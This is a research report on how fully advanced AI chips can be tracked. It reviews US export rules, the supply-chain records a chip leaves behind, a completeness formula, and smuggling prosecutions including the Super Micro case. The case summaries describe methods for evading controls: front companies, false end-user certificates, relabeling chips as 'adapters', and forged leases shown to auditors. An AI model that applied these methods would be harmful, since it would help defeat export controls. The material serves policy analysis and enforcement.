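# Smuggled AI chips as evidence of how completely chips can be tracked

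## What records exist of where AI chips are, and what would complete tracking mean?

AI chips are processors built for the large matrix calculations used to train and run AI models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the advanced ones, and the United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022. Many have reached China anyway, reportedly through shell companies (firms with little or no real business that hide the true buyer), resellers in third countries and overseas cloud companies. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3, 2026 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025 combined.

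*Diversion* is export officials' term for moving a chip from its declared buyer, place or use to a prohibited one. Most discussion of diversion is about enforcement, but the cases are also evidence of how much anyone knows about where the world's AI chips are. Every smuggled chip had a maker, a first buyer and some paperwork that somebody believed for a while.

### Which chips the United States controls

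The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, administers the export rules. According to *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023), its October 2022 rule covered chips that matched the A100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2020, in both computing performance and interconnect bandwidth (the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips). The H100 of 2022 met both thresholds. Nvidia responded to the rule with the A800 and H800, versions with a slower interconnect that it sold only in China.

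In October 2023 BIS closed that opening by replacing the interconnect test with limits based on total processing performance, or TPP (trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation), and performance per unit of chip area. The A800 and H800 now needed licenses too. Nvidia then designed a much weaker chip, the H20, to fit under the new limits. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 also required a license. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had assured it that licenses would be granted, and that it would resume sales.

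BIS also changed its rules for the rest of the world. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. Four months later it announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally rescind most of it until November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. BIS followed on January 15, 2026 with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moved license applications for such exports from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory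 bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H100 and H200, with a TPP of roughly 15,800, fall within those limits, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell-generation B200 far exceeds them.

The conditions are fairly demanding on paper. The exporter must certify that total shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States, and that the Chinese customer will screen remote users of the chips. The exporter must also list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. An independent American laboratory must confirm the chips' specifications before export, though it may test only a sample from each batch. The lighter review applies only to exports from the United States, so an application to send an H200 from Malaysia to China still faces a presumption of denial.

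Deliveries of H200 chips were still negligible in July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). By August some had arrived under import licenses that Beijing granted case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In the quarter that ended on October 25, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and systems from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. In November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

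Because of these reversals, a chip's model and location are no longer enough to determine whether it is in China legally. An H800 that a Chinese company bought in the summer of 2023 is lawful, but one shipped there the following winter without a license is contraband. Since 2026, an H200 in Shenzhen may be either. To tell which, an inspector needs the chip's serial number and a record to match it against.

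### From the factory to the data center

TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most of Nvidia's AI chips. Server makers such as Super Micro and Dell then build them into servers, commonly eight to a machine. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the routes from there to the customer. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia and some from a server maker. Others buy through the wholesale trade, where a few large distributors (mainly TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics) supply many small resellers around the world and rarely deal with the final customer.

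The table below follows a hypothetical chip that takes the longest route, through a distributor and a reseller, to a data center in Malaysia. Avellar and Grunewald would have an auditor compare the export and shipping documents; the rest are ordinary company records.

| Step | Record | Who holds it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Serial number; in recent models also a secret key inside the chip | Nvidia and its suppliers | Every later owner |
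| Server assembly | Server serial number, usually with a list of the chips inside | Server maker | Where the server goes after sale |
| First sale | Purchase order, invoice, end-user certificate | Seller and buyer | Whether the buyer told the truth about the end user |
| Export | License, where the rules require one; electronic export filing | BIS; for filings also the customs and census agencies | What happens after the shipment |
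| Transport | Air waybill or bill of lading; carrier's tracking data | Carrier, sender and recipient | Whether the contents match the description |
| Arrival | Warehouse receiving report | Receiving company | How long the goods stay |
| Resale abroad | Invoice between two foreign companies | Those two companies | Nearly everything, for an outsider |
| Installation | Data center's own equipment list | Operator | Who uses the chips over the network |

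This chain depends most on the end-user certificate, which Avellar and Grunewald call an end-use or end-user statement. In it, the buyer declares who will finally operate the chips (the *end user*) and for what purpose. The certificate is a promise about the future, and the buyer has the best reason to lie, if anyone in the chain is lying. A forged certificate can look the same as an honest one in the seller's files.

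The US government's own records are limited. An exporter or its freight forwarder files shipment details in the Automated Export System, which returns a transaction number as proof of filing. BIS can consult these filings, but they are not public. They list quantities and parties, so a filing for 64 eight-chip servers does not identify each of the 512 chips inside. The system covers goods that leave the United States, so a server assembled in Taiwan and sold to Malaysia need not appear in it, even though US export rules still apply to the chips.

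Licenses have a similar gap. A license application is the fullest record the system can produce. It names the end user and lets BIS ask questions before anything ships. But applications were often never made for sales to the places smugglers found most convenient. For years, a sale to Malaysia or Singapore generally needed no license unless the buyer belonged to a Chinese group or another restricted party. BIS added a general requirement for those two countries and three others only in the interim rule of November 2026.

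Outsiders usually lose track of a chip when it is resold. Nvidia and the server makers are liable for a reseller's actions only if they had "knowledge" that it intended to divert the goods. Under BIS guidance, a seller must inquire when a transaction shows warning signs and may not deliberately avoid information. A foreign reseller is also liable under US law, but checking its records requires its government's cooperation or an inspection abroad. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that following every chip through every sale is not feasible, and they would limit document checks mainly to direct sales by American companies and their subsidiaries. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia cannot fully track its chips after selling them because server makers pass them on to data centers and cloud companies, as the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported in *Глава Nvidia визнав, що компанія не може відстежувати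 всі продані ШІ-чипи* (2026).

License applications and export filings give BIS a running total of shipments, but Avellar and Grunewald point out in discussing inspections that the general record-keeping rules do not require anyone to log which chips are on site today. An inspector who visits a Malaysian data center may know that 2,000 chips went to its owner in 2024 but have no official list of what should be in the racks now. The exception is a small class of approved facilities, Data Center Validated End Users, which must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year.

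No one maintains a general registry that lists individual AI chips by serial number, with each chip's current owner and location. Grunewald and Aird urged BIS to create one for controlled chips outside the United States in October 2023, when they thought smugglers had probably brought only hundreds of chips into China that year. Three years later, Congress was still negotiating the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of location check or inspection for exported chips, according to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Nvidia has begun to require monitoring software from some cloud companies outside the United States, which gives it a partial view of where its chips are.

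### Measuring how complete the records are

Call the number of existing AI chips N, and let U be the number whose record is missing or false. *Tracking completeness* is then

C = 1 − U/N

or in words, the share of existing AI chips whose recorded holder and location are true at a given time. The time matters. A list that was perfect in January decays with every unreported sale.

A chip can go astray in the records in two ways, and a third problem can arise even when the record is right.

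A **missing record** means that nobody ever entered the chip in the list. It may have left the factory outside the normal count or gone to a country or buyer that the reporting rules did not cover. Under today's rules, most of the world's chips would be in this category because no list of them exists.

A **false record** lists a chip under a holder or site that no longer has it. The entry looks the same whether it is out of date, as when a company sells old servers and doesn't report the sale, or was falsified from the start, as when a shell company signs for servers that go straight on to China.

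A chip has a **hidden user** when its recorded location and holder are correct but someone other than the holder uses it. This can happen through *remote access*, in which a customer in another country uses chips over a network. Such a chip does not count toward U because its record is correct. Completeness can therefore be 100% even while a prohibited company trains models on the recorded chips.

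The distinction between missing and false records also decides how one could measure C. Missing records show up in a comparison of totals, since the maker knows how many chips it has produced. If the registry lists R chips, then N − R are missing (leaving aside chips that have since been scrapped). False records do not show up in any total. Someone has to draw entries at random and go and look. If a fraction f of the listed chips turn out not to be where the list places them, then

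C = (R/N) × (1 − f)

As a hypothetical example, if 10 million chips exist, a registry lists 9.8 million, and inspectors who check 1,000 random entries find 10 false, then C is 0.98 × 0.99, or about 97%, and U is about 298,000 chips. Of these, 200,000 are missing from the list and an estimated 98,000 are listed falsely. The second figure is uncertain, because 10 false entries in a sample of 1,000 are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with about 47,000 to 180,000 false entries in the whole registry. That range also assumes that inspectors can enter every site and recognize a dummy. No one can currently do this calculation with real figures, because R is close to zero outside the approved data centers and the makers' own books.

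A count of chips also treats powerful and weak chips alike. Analysts therefore convert counts to *H100-equivalents* (H100e), where one H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. An A100 is about 0.3 H100e, an H20 is 0.15 and a B200 is about 2.3, measured by peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. If the chips in a stock average one H100e each, a registry that misses 1% of them, all B200s, misses 2.3% of the computing capacity. Smugglers have strong reason to prefer more powerful chips, so a completeness figure based on chip counts probably overstates the share of computing capacity that the records cover.

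The completeness of tracking depends as much on how long errors last as on how often they arise. *Detection lag* is the time from the first diversion in a scheme to the scheme's discovery. The first outside suspicion, the first official action and the first public charge can be far apart, so a lag figure means little without a definition of discovery. If smugglers divert 2,000 chips a month and the authorities discover each diversion after 18 months, about 36,000 diverted chips are undetected at any moment. The number would be higher if some diversions were never discovered, because those chips would keep accumulating.

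Besides documents and visits, trackers could use *attestation*, a cryptographic proof of which chip is responding and what state it is in. A checker sends the chip a fresh random number, which prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. The chip signs that number, together with a description of its firmware and settings, using a private key that is not supposed to leave the silicon. The checker then tests the signature against the maker's certificate. A copied serial-number sticker would not pass this test. Attestation alone does not show where the chip is, so proposals for *location verification* also time how long the signed reply takes to reach servers at known places. A chip in a crate cannot reply at all, and attestation does not identify the person renting the machine. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying chip location and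 verifying what chips compute as two separate open problems.

A developer or a state may one day want to prove that a certain model was trained only on declared chips. Inspectors can examine the declared chips, but their ability to rule out the use of others is limited by how many chips are unaccounted for. If records covered 99% of 10 million chips, 100,000 would be unaccounted for, while Grunewald and Aird put the exclusive holdings of a leading AI developer in 2023 at tens of thousands. Whether anyone could gather that many stray chips for one training run is a separate question, but the records alone could not rule it out. Existing AI laws do not fill this gap. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own figures for computing power, and that none has an independent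 technical means of checking whether developers have disclosed all the relevant training runs. Even a perfect registry would not reveal every user, since a developer could rent correctly recorded chips under another company's name and leave them out of its declaration.

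## How do controlled chips leave the records?

Prosecutors in the United States, Singapore and Taiwan have described how Nvidia chips disappeared from the records after a seller invoiced them and before they reached a buyer in China. Alan Hao Hsu, who owns a Texas company, has pleaded guilty, but most of the other accounts below are unproven allegations. In American federal courts, a criminal complaint rests on an investigator's sworn statement and has to show only probable cause, and an indictment is a grand jury's formal charge.

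### Front companies in the United States

*Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025) summarizes an indictment of four men. Prosecutors allege that three of them found customers in China and placed orders through two American companies. Two of the three, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, controlled one of these companies, Janford Realtor LLC of Tampa, Florida, which prosecutors say never took part in a real estate transaction. The fourth man, Brian Raymond, owned an Alabama distributor licensed to sell Nvidia products and allegedly supplied some of the chips.

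The group allegedly sent 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that Janford received $3.89 million in wire transfers from China.

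A supplier could truthfully record that it had sold A100s to Janford, a company in Tampa. But Janford was a realtor in name only, and the men allegedly forged the contracts and shipping papers used to export the chips. An auditor who followed the sales records would have found that Janford had no data center and no houses to sell.

Hsu's company, Hao Global, is the best-documented case. He and the company pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China. Dennis reports that the US attorney in Houston described Hao Global as a shell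 company with almost no assets.

The Wire China traced one of the orders. In January 2025 Hsu paid the computer maker Lenovo a $1.5 million deposit on 300 baseboards, the circuit boards that each carry eight chips inside a server. The full order was for 2,400 chips and was worth $55.6 million. Hsu falsely told Lenovo that the end user was an AI company in Thailand. Lenovo's file would therefore have had the correct model, quantity, price and buyer, but the wrong end user. BIS agents detained the first part of the order when Hsu tried to export it through Atlanta in February.

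Hsu then changed strategy. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), written by a BIS agent, is against Benlin Yuan, who ran an IT company in Virginia. It alleges that in March a Houston company, which matches Hao Global's description, collected chips from a large American technology company, and that the chips went to a warehouse in New York. It also alleges that the Chinese logistics company directing the goods gave the warehouse the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets, but usually no description of the contents.

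In May, at a New Jersey warehouse leased by the same operator, an undercover agent watched two men cover Nvidia labels with labels for "Sandkyan", a brand that apparently does not exist. The new box labels described the goods as an "adapter group" made in Taiwan and carried new serial numbers. In *Criminal Complaint*, O'Neill (2025), another BIS agent, accuses Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in Brooklyn, of hiring the men. One of them told agents that he had relabeled goods for Gong four or five times.

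The export filings repeated the false description. From March to May 2025, Fox writes, a New York shipping company filed exports of "adapters" to an air freight facility near Toronto and stated that they needed no license. The filings named a Colorado company as the American party to the sale, but its address was a co-working space where nobody had heard of it. A bill of lading from the same weeks named a Hong Kong logistics company as the final recipient of three pallets of "adapter groups", which agents believe were Nvidia chips. That document apparently named the real recipient but misdescribed the goods. The chips therefore disappeared from the records inside the United States, before any customs officer abroad could have checked the paperwork.

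Even agents who had the hardware in front of them had trouble identifying some of it. BIS detained 179 items worth about $30.3 million, if each of 14 boxes of H200s counts as one item. Agents could not identify the model of 23 of the baseboards because someone had altered the labels. The owners thought a thief had taken the goods, and sent inspectors with an inventory to check them before paying for their return. That inventory also comes to 179 items, including the same 91 H200 baseboards that BIS counted, so the alleged smugglers seem to have had the most accurate record of these chips.

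Prosecutors charged Yuan and Gong separately with conspiracy, and Hsu's plea does not settle their cases. Yuan allegedly organized the inspectors and helped devise a false story for BIS about the final customer.

A California company, ALX Solutions, allegedly used a simpler method for longer. The Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Complaint Alleging they Illegally Shipped to China* describes exports by the company's operators, Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, from October 2022 to July 2025. ALX made at least 21 shipments to freight forwarders and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Those recipients never paid ALX, but companies in Hong Kong and China did, including one that sent $1 million in January 2024.

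An accurate export record can be almost useless for tracking chips if it names a freight forwarder, because forwarders receive goods on behalf of others.

ALX also reportedly bought 205 H100s from Super Micro for a Singapore customer. Coinlive's *US Cracks Down On Illegal AI Chip Exports* describes a 2023 invoice for more than $28.4 million and a US official's finding that the named customer did not exist at its stated address. The invoice and the chip count probably describe different goods, because together they imply a price of about $139,000 a chip, six times the price in Hao Global's Lenovo order. In either case, Super Micro's record correctly identified ALX as the direct customer but misidentified the customer ALX was buying for.

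### Buyers and resellers in third countries

Singapore is prosecuting a similar case, in which the buyer allegedly lied to the supplier. Li Ming, a Chinese national, is charged with defrauding Super Micro. In 2023 he allegedly told the company that a firm he controlled, Luxuriate Your Life, would be the end user of the servers it was buying, according to Singapore Law Watch's *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers*. Two other men, Wei and Woon, also face charges in connection with the servers, which likely contained Nvidia chips and were reportedly worth $390 million.

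If the charge is correct, Super Micro's records named a company that was involved in the sale but wrongly listed it as the user of the servers. A conviction would establish that Li lied about who would use them, but it would not by itself establish where they went, since the charge is fraud on the seller and not illegal export.

On August 24, 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people over an alleged deception involving 130 servers with B300 chips, a recent Nvidia model, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) puts the number charged at eight. The defendants include an Nvidia manager surnamed Chang and two people who worked for Super Micro. Chang's is the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over alleged illegal exports, according to China Economic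 Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).

Prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers reached China: 50 through Indonesia, eight through Japan and Hong Kong, and 16 directly. The remaining 56 never left Taiwan. If each server held eight chips, as is common, about 590 chips reached China.

Company staff were supposed to visit any client that bought more than eight such servers. Prosecutors call Chang the "key figure" who authorized the release of the chips. Other defendants allegedly set up a company in Japan, built fake websites and falsified information about the sales. The makers may well have recorded every server's model and number correctly, but the approval to release the servers was allegedly corrupt from the start. ABC News also reports Super Micro's statement that its cooperation with the Taiwanese authorities led to the two arrests.

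Greg Lui's case involves both an American seller and foreign intermediaries. Lui owned EarthMade Computer, a reseller near Los Angeles that, unlike Janford, appears to have been an ordinary computer business. Federal agents arrested him on October 1, 2026, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million in servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026).

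*Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes how Lui and others allegedly bought servers through EarthMade in 2023 and 2024, sent them to Malaysia and Singapore, and re-exported them to China without licenses. Their documents named permitted end users and destinations. Two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million between January and October 2024, which is odd because shipping companies normally transport servers rather than buy them.

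In one transaction, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and had them shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. One of his alleged partners later told an official in Malaysia that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China. The American documents for the shipment were apparently accurate as far as Kuala Lumpur, and the next true statement about where the servers were came from that partner. At the same price per server, $300 million would buy roughly 1,000 servers, or more than 8,000 chips at eight to a server, though prosecutors have not published a count.

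Some buyers of this kind never got the chips. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes the case against Tommy Shad English, Matthew Kelly and Stanley Yi Zheng, who allegedly invented end users in Thailand. In October 2023 English ordered 750 servers worth $170 million, 600 of which allegedly contained chips that needed a license for export to China. One company's compliance controls stopped the order.

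The server maker also suspended an order for 232 servers, worth $61.8 million, and refunded the partial payment after employees of the chip maker voiced suspicions, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. A later request in April 2024 also failed. Gerut describes it as a request for 500 servers, and CRN as one for 500 H100 chips, which would fill only about 63 eight-chip servers. The paperwork in these transactions named a false end user, but the seller kept the chips.

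### Small lots and the open market in China

Individuals can smuggle chips without a company. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 on a Chinese student who had carried six Nvidia chips home from Singapore in a suitcase. A year earlier, Reuters had found traders in China selling A100s in small numbers. Some supplier presumably recorded each of these chips as a normal sale. After that there may be no record, even a false one, because a traveler with a few chips files no end-user certificate and a trader who pays cash has no reason to record the purchase.

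Prosecutors have little evidence in cases of chips smuggled in luggage, and the amounts are small for the effort an international investigation takes. The luggage trade also helped shape early impressions of chip smuggling. Grunewald and Aird estimated in 2023 that smugglers had probably brought in only hundreds of chips that year, which is consistent with small loads carried in luggage. Prosecutors now say that Lui's alleged scheme, which involved containers of servers, began that same year.

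Smuggled chips are easier to see once they are inside China. US law prohibits exporting them there without a license, but Chinese law does not prohibit people in China from selling them to each other. A trader in Shenzhen can therefore advertise smuggled H100s with little fear of the local police. The ad can include the model number, which the smuggler in Texas has to hide by calling the chips adapters. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors openly advertising what they said were restricted Nvidia chips. This trade is a *gray market*, meaning that the chips are sold outside the maker's authorized channels, whether or not the sale is illegal where it happens.

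It is not entirely clear how far this tolerance extends. Beijing has required import licenses for the H200, so a chip's entry into China may have violated Chinese rules as well as American ones, even if reselling it there is lawful.

An advertisement also doesn't prove that chips were smuggled, because the seller may not have them, or they may have entered China legally. Sellers don't normally publish serial numbers, so outsiders can see which model is on sale but not whose records the chips left. Someone who bought a chip could find out by reading its serial number, provided that Nvidia or the server maker checked the number against its sales and identified the first buyer.

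Repairs could also bring a chip's serial number back to Nvidia, but the company told Gerut that it doesn't service or support diverted systems. This policy presumably makes smuggled chips less attractive, but it also gives their owners no reason to contact the one company that could recognize them.

### The cases side by side

The table shows each case at its latest reported stage, and some may have progressed since. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence across five American cases, but mostly does not match them to defendants.

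| Case | Chips or servers | Value | Legal status | Latest development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100s allegedly exported; 50 H200s and 10 supercomputers with H100s stopped | $3.89 million in payments from China | Four men indicted, November 2025 | In May 2026 prosecutors were seeking forfeiture of the 50 H200s |
| Hao Global, Texas | H100s and H200s, total number unstated | At least $160 million exported or attempted | Owner and company pleaded guilty, October 2025 | Sentencing date of February 18, 2026 |
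| Yuan and Gong, same network | 179 detained items, mostly eight-chip baseboards and servers | About $30.3 million | Criminal complaints, November and December 2025 | Both men in custody in December 2025 |
| ALX Solutions, California | 205 H100s in one reported sale; at least 21 shipments in all | Tens of millions of dollars | Criminal complaint, August 2025 | Arraignment date of September 11, 2025 |
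| Li, Wei and Woon, Singapore | Servers that likely contained Nvidia chips | Reportedly $390 million | Three men charged | New charges in early 2025 |
| Keelung case, Taiwan | 130 B300 servers, of which 74 allegedly reached China | Unstated | Eight or nine people indicted, August 2026 | Prosecutors are seeking the maximum five years for four defendants |
| Lui and EarthMade, California | Servers, total number unstated | More than $300 million | Lui indicted, September 2026 | Arrest on October 1, 2026 |
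| English, Kelly and Zheng | Failed orders, the largest for 750 servers | $170 million for the largest | Charged, March 2026 | In May 2026 prosecutors had until June to decide on formal charges |

The values do not add up to a meaningful total. Dennis counts roughly $974 million across four federal cases, but more than half of that comes from the Super Micro insider case, in which prosecutors allege a $2.5 billion scheme. Hao Global's $160 million includes attempted exports and may overlap with the $30.3 million of detained goods, while Janford's figure is the money it received. Chip counts would be more useful for tracking, but most of the American charges are stated in dollars.

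### Were the chips recorded correctly at first sale?

The cases partly support the conclusion that most smuggled chips were correctly recorded when they were first sold and went missing at a later sale. A sales record contains at least three claims: what the seller supplied, who bought it, and who will use it. Prosecutors do not allege in any of these cases that chips left the factory uncounted, or that an honest seller wrote down the wrong model or number. The direct buyer's name was usually right as well, although the buyer was sometimes a company set up mainly to appear as the buyer in the records.

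Hsu, however, gave Lenovo a false claim about the end user. Prosecutors allege that the defendants did the same in the ALX, Singapore, Lui and English cases, and falsified information about the sales in Taiwan. In those cases, the most important part of the record was wrong before the chips had gone anywhere. Janford comes closest to the simple version, since its chips had apparently passed through at least one distributor before they reached the front company, but there too the distributor's owner is a defendant.

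The goods and the first buyer were generally on record, but the declared end user was false from the beginning, and the recorded location became false within weeks or months, when the chips moved. The trail didn't always end with a sale. In the Hao Global network, it ended when the goods were relabeled in a warehouse, while they still belonged to the same people. For Lui's 27 servers, it ended when someone moved them on from Kuala Lumpur, regardless of the ownership shown on the invoices. Sixteen of the Taiwanese servers allegedly went straight to China without a stop in a third country.

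In terms of the completeness formula, these records are false rather than missing, so comparing totals would not have revealed them. Prosecutors in one Los Angeles case said that export paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore also appeared valid when the goods left, because those destinations did not then require a license, EconoTimes reports.

Payment records were often more accurate than the shipping papers. Chinese money funded Hao Global and, allegedly, Janford and ALX, even when their export documents named Thailand or Singapore. But banks held the payment records, and a bank has no particular reason to know that a wire transfer from Hong Kong does not match the recipient on an air waybill.

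All of this evidence comes from a skewed sample. Five of the seven schemes in the table (counting Yuan and Gong as part of Hao Global's network) are American prosecutions, and American prosecutors mostly find schemes with an American seller, exporter or defendant. Those schemes also leave more documents that investigators can obtain. If a server built in Taiwan goes to China through Indonesia, there may be no American export filing and nobody in the United States to arrest. The Indonesian route in the Keelung case is public because Taiwanese prosecutors pursued it. A defense lawyer told Gerut that most such investigations take years, so the American cases also largely leave out the schemes of 2026.

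The type of crime skews the sample further. Prosecutors can use documents to prove that someone lied to a seller or to the government, so schemes with a false end user are more likely to reach court. A data center might instead buy chips honestly, use them for two years and sell them to a dealer who sends them to China. The first sale would be correct, and the original owner may have committed no offense. Such chips would fit the simple generalization but would rarely appear in an indictment. It is hard to tell from court records how common they are, so the false end user may be less typical of smuggled chips in general than of the ones prosecutors know about.

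## How did false records survive audits and inspections in the Super Micro case?

In most of the cases above, a buyer allegedly lied to the seller, but in the largest American case, prosecutors allege that senior people at the seller helped write the lies. On March 19, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men connected with Super Micro (now styled Supermicro), which is not a defendant. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and was its senior vice president of business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office (he is not the Nvidia manager surnamed Chang in the Keelung case). Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer".

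The servers in this case got out despite scrutiny. Prosecutors say that Super Micro's compliance staff had doubts, held up shipments and arranged audits, and that a US official later visited too.

### The charges and the guilty plea

According to *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use. The indictment calls the company "Company-1". Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics company allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

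Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say "massive quantities" of servers went on to China, but they give only one specific figure: at least $510 million worth allegedly went there in about three weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. Press accounts often treat the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled goods, which prosecutors have not alleged.

Neither sum comes with a chip count, but the price per server in Lui's Kuala Lumpur order allows a rough estimate. At that price, $510 million would buy about 1,800 servers, or 14,500 chips at eight per server, and the full $2.5 billion would buy about 8,900 servers, or 71,000 chips. The larger total is enough to matter in any national estimate. The true numbers are probably lower, because the indictment also covers servers with B200s, which cost more. *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting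 Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a near-identical release from the Department of Justice, quotes an FBI official referring to "hundreds of servers". That would fit the $510 million in spring shipments only if each server cost more than $510,000, nearly twice what Lui allegedly paid.

Some press accounts mention 2,107 servers. That number is plausible for the spring shipments because it implies a price of about $242,000 a server, but it appears in neither release. Counts of smuggled chips should exclude it until someone traces it to a court record.

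The indictment does not name Company-1. Wccftech, a technology news site, cites reports that Company-1 is OBON, an AI company in Bangkok, and that the equipment ended up at the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Alibaba denies any business relationship with OBON, Super Micro or the brokers, and says it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centers.

Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). His trial, originally set for November 2026, is now due in March 2027. *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that the delay came after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that a grand jury had subpoenaed the company, which might produce documents useful to the defense.

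Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters story, lists four conspiracy counts: conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods out of the United States, defraud the country and obstruct justice. The March indictment did not include the obstruction count. Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reports that the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors and that the court will sentence Sun in September 2027. Chang has not appeared in court.

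By pleading guilty, Sun admitted that there was a conspiracy to export servers without licenses. News reports of the plea give the counts but not the facts he accepted, so the details of each audit below remain allegations. His plea also proves nothing against Liaw or Chang.

### The buyer's documents

Super Micro's staff had to approve each allocation of servers. To get that approval, the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false documents and messages that named Company-1 as the end user. When people at Super Micro asked further questions, the defendants used encrypted messaging apps to exchange draft answers with false information about Company-1's sales and operations, according to a passage of the indictment in CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*. If the allegation is true, a compliance officer who compared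 the customer's answers with information from Super Micro's own sales side might have found that they agreed, because the same people were responsible for both.

The compliance team became suspicious anyway. As Company-1's purchases grew, the team put holds on shipments and began audits, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which goes through the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to remove the holds, and the defendants allegedly pressured some compliance staff.

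Vetting failed here because the people whose job was to stop a doubtful sale had less power in the company than a co-founder who allegedly wanted it to go through, not because they lacked information. The Wire China reports that one in every 20 dollars Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025 came from the alleged front company, so refusing this customer would also have noticeably hurt the company's results.

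An auditor could also check whether the buyer had a large enough data center. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 8,900 such servers would need roughly 90 megawatts before cooling. Only a buyer with a very large data center could be using them all. Chang allegedly helped produce false lease agreements that made it look as if Company-1 had enough space.

The lease was a private contract, and it came from the people the compliance team was trying to check. The landlord or the local power company could have contradicted it, but neither had any reason to contact Super Micro.

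### The audits of 2024 and 2025

Super Micro's accounting firm, EY, resigned mid-audit in 2024, and a board member, Susie Giordano, led a review of the company. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, reports that the review covered 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls or knew of any diversion. By the prosecutors' timeline, the alleged scheme was under way at the time, and Liaw had rejoined the board in December 2023.

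The scope of the review explains much of this result. The newsletter Deep Quarry quotes Super Micro's statement that the reviewers focused on whether the transactions complied with export rules "at the time of shipment". Many sales to Southeast Asia needed no license at the time. If a certificate named the local buyer as the end user, the sale could look compliant on the day the servers shipped, even if they were on their way to China a week later.

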